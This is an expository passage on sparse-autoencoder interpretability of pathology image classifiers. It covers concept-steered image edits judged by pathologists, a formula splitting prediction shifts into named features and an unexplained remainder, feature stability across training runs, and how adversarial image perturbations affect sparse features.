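Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases without knowing which method had produced which image. Two pathologists read each case, giving 60 readings for each question. In 55 readings, the pathologist rated SCALE's image as more plausible than both alternatives. In 58, the pathologist judged the edited image closer to the target class than the original.

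The plausibility test was fairly easy to pass, because an image could beat both alternatives and still look unlike real tissue. One alternative steered a single feature, which the group says often produced artefacts or unintended changes. The other drew each block separately and left visible seams. MoPaDi's reviewers had the harder task of telling synthetic tiles from real ones.

The comparison with the original image is more useful, but the original always came from a different class, so any noticeable change in the right direction would have been enough for the edited image to be chosen. The 58 readings are good evidence that the edits show what the group intended, but not of which part of the edit the classifier responded to.

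### What else changes along with the concept

The generator changes far more than the concept. In test regions with 48 edited tiles, the average pixel value changed by 49 levels out of 255, more than twice the universal noise pattern's limit of 20. The prototype also includes any other features its ten tiles share. If most of them came from one hospital, moving a tile towards m would also move it towards that hospital's signature. Qin and colleagues found that normalising the colours made no meaningful difference, which is some evidence against stain as the cause. But Howard and colleagues found that hospital signatures largely remained after stain normalisation.

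As Qin and colleagues point out, a large prediction shift without a coherent change in the tissue may reveal a spurious cue, but a coherent change doesn't rule one out. An edit could draw convincing keratin and also sharpen the image slightly, and the classifier might respond only to the sharpness.

The obvious control is an equally large edit towards an irrelevant concept, but the group reports none. Its controls edited random tiles, steered a single feature or drew the blocks separately. For colon, an experimenter could steer normal tissue towards striated muscle until the finished tiles' embeddings had moved as far as they do in the tumour edit. If the tumour probability rose nearly as much, the classifier would be reacting to redrawn or unfamiliar tissue rather than to tumour. The experimenter could also build a second prototype from tiles that lack the concept but come from the same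 slides as the original ten, so that both sets share the same stain and scanner.

One reassuring result, though from only a single kidney region, suggests that redrawing alone has little effect. The tumour probability was 0.013 with no tiles edited and 0.021 at zero steering strength. If the second figure comes from tiles that the generator redrew without steering, redrawing added only about half a logit unit.

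Steering a single feature would isolate the concept better, if it worked. Real tiles activate features in combination, so raising one alone can produce an embedding unlike that of any real tile. The generator was not trained on such embeddings, which probably explains the artefacts. The choice is therefore between a realistic edit that changes many features and an isolated edit that may not look like tissue.

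Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues had more success with single features in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*. As they increased a lymphocyte feature of the foundation model Virchow2, the generated tiles showed more lymphocytes. It is unclear whether this worked better because their autoencoder allows only 30 active features per tile or because they used a different encoder and generator.

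They also tested a tumour classifier by editing embeddings directly, without generating images. They took 1,000 lymph node tiles that the classifier had labelled tumour, ranked each tile's features by integrated gradients, and switched them off in order. Switching off the top five changed the prediction to normal for over 80% of the tiles. This is more direct evidence about the classifier than a redrawn image, where the generator may introduce other changes. As a control, they switched features off in random order, but this doesn't match the features for how active they are. A stricter comparison would be to switch off five low-ranked features that are as active as the top five.

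### Splitting a shift into features and a remainder

If the classifier's last layer is linear, an experimenter can calculate how much each feature contributed to any prediction shift. Let r be the part of the embedding that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so that

z = Σₖ aₖdₖ + c + r.

The classifier's logit is w·z plus a constant. Subtracting the original image's logit from the changed image's removes both constants and leaves

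Δlogit = Σₖ (w·dₖ)Δaₖ + w·Δr.

This formula is derived here, and no published work seems to use it to explain a shift between two images. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) gives the same kind of identity for the score of a single slide.

In this invented example, an attack lowers a tile's tumour logit by 6.

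| Part of the embedding | Effect per unit, w·dₖ | Change in activation, Δaₖ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells | 0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Lymphocytes | −0.25 | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| Fibrous stroma | 0.3 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| All named features | | | −1.0 |
| Remainder, w·Δr | | | −5.0 |
| Total | | | −6.0 |

The attack weakened the model's tumour-cell feature, but the named features together explain only 1 of the 6 units of the shift. The other 5 come from movement that the autoencoder can't represent, so looking only at the features leaves most of the shift unexplained.

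The remainder can account for most of the change in the logit even when it is small. Suppose the named features move the embedding by a distance of 4, almost at right angles to w, and change the logit by only −1. The remainder moves it by just 0.5, but directly against w, which has a length of 10, so the logit changes by another −5. The autoencoder's named features would then account for about 98% of the squared movement but only one sixth of the change in the logit.

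Qin and colleagues could also use the formula to test SCALE's edits. In the kidney region, increasing the steering strength from 0 to 40% raised the tumour probability from 0.021 to 0.999, or by about 10.7 in the logit. The target concept's average activation in the edited tiles rose by 2.29. If the last layer is linear and the edited tiles received all the attention, the concept could explain the whole rise in the logit only if w·d were about 4.7 for that feature. Qin and colleagues could calculate the true value from the networks they already have. If it were 0.5, for example, the target concept would account for about a tenth of the rise.

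For a whole slide, the experimenter can apply the formula to the pooled embedding, and the sum stays exact even if the attention weights change. But a feature may rise only because attention has moved to tiles that already contained it. Comparing individual tiles before and after the edit would show whether the tissue itself had changed.

If the network after the embedding isn't linear, the formula no longer holds exactly, but an experimenter can still change the features and the remainder separately. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) edit features this way in general image models. They compute the reconstruction error, change a chosen feature, decode the result and add the original error back, so any change in the output comes from the edited feature.

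### What the remainder may contain

Lazard and colleagues' method, SCOPE, uses a fixed list of 989 pathology terms instead of learned features. A model trained on both images and text represents the terms and the tissue in the same space, and SCOPE approximates each slide's embedding with about 25 of the terms. They then measured how a classifier performs without the part of the embedding that the terms don't capture. The table gives the AUROC of the full classifier and of this terms-only version. The external slides come from another public collection.

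| Task | TCGA, full | TCGA, terms only | External, full | External, terms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer type | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Basal-like breast cancer | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Microsatellite instability | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Discarding the remainder, meaning everything outside the named terms, lowered AUROC by an average of only 2 points across seven TCGA tasks. For microsatellite instability on external slides, the drop was 12 points, though there were only 73 such slides. The remainder evidently contained useful information, so it would be wrong to treat it all as noise. In an edited image, part of its effect could be a meaningful response to tissue that the named terms don't cover.

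A feature can also have a name without being relevant. Kim and colleagues found five features for tissue folds, and Witte and colleagues found features that indicate the scanner.

SCOPE's terms also show that names can be unreliable. Lazard and colleagues had a language model turn each class's terms into a short description and compare it with a pathologist-approved one. The descriptions averaged 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for random terms. With two other image-and-text models, the scores were 0.27 and 0.22, even though the classifiers built on them had AUROCs above 0.86. The scores measure agreement with known pathology, so even a high score would mainly show that an explanation is plausible.

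Learned features also usually leave part of the embedding unexplained. With 30 active features, Kim and colleagues reconstructed just over 80% of the variance in Virchow2's embeddings. Replacing the embeddings with these reconstructions barely changed the classifiers' outputs, which suggests that the missing part matters little on ordinary tiles. It may matter more under attack, because an attack can push the embedding in directions along which ordinary tiles hardly vary, and reconstructing ordinary tiles barely requires the autoencoder to learn those directions.

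An autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs well without learning meaningful features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on embeddings of CT and MRI images. The autoencoders reconstructed 89% to 94% of the variance for one foundation model and 65% to 84% for another. They reconstructed up to 92% for a network with random weights, but the resulting features identified anatomy poorly, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.65.

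### Whether the features are stable and sensitive

Two autoencoders trained on the same embeddings from different random starts can learn different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features had little effect individually, but groups of them covered the same few dimensions in each run and divided those dimensions differently.

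The formula can give the same group total even when autoencoders divide a concept into different features. For example, one autoencoder might attribute −0.6 to lymphocytes and −0.4 to inflamed stroma, while another might attribute −1.0 to a single inflammation feature. Experimenters should therefore train several autoencoders and report the totals that recur.

Features are hard to match between runs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as paired if its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with one in the other run, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. A classifier's w could therefore be at right angles to one direction, so that the feature contributes nothing, and still have a similarity of 0.71 with the other.

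*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends also checking whether removing the paired features has the same effect on the output. In DINOv2, a general image model, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. Whether it also rises in encoders trained in other ways is unknown, and nobody seems to have run the test on a pathology model.

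A stable feature can still fail to respond to the concept it is named after. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this in language models by generating new texts similar to those that activate a feature and counting how often the feature responded. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts. People rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, so most of the failures were due to the features rather than the generated texts.

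Only 6% of the interpretable features were that insensitive, but the study left out rare features, and larger dictionaries did worse. Plain ReLU autoencoders, the type that SCALE uses, were among the least sensitive. If tissue features behave similarly, an unchanged mucin feature is weak evidence that the mucin stayed the same. Researchers could test this by using CPathOGen to generate pairs of tiles with known differences in the number of immune cells, then checking whether a lymphocyte feature is always higher in the tile with more immune cells.

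### What attacks do to sparse features

The few studies of attacks and sparse features mostly count or compare activations. None seems to have separated the part of an attack's effect on a tissue classifier that the features account for from the part they don't. Gorton and Lewis found that more features were active under attack, but they later corrected a plotting error that had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images in one of their figures.

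*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the number, overlap and strength of active features in a vision transformer for original, attacked and randomly noised images, and presents the comparison as exploratory. The random noise is a valuable control because a feature that responds as much to harmless noise as to the attack is unlikely to explain the changed prediction.

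*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a more practical use, which is to detect attacks on models that handle both images and text. It selects the features that best separate attacked images from clean ones. Such a feature may not help change the prediction, though, because its direction may be at right angles to w.

Applying the formula to the attacked breast or kidney tiles would be straightforward once someone had trained an autoencoder on that classifier's embeddings. The experimenter should repeat the calculation for random noise of the same size and for a second scan of the same tissue. If the remainder dominates only under attack, the attack probably exploits something missing from the dictionary. If named features dominate, the experimenter can compare their directions with the centre direction to see whether the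 attack imitates slides from another hospital.

Analyzing the universal noise pattern would still require comparing many tiles, because the contributions for a single tile would add up exactly to the shift even if the pattern had made all embeddings alike.
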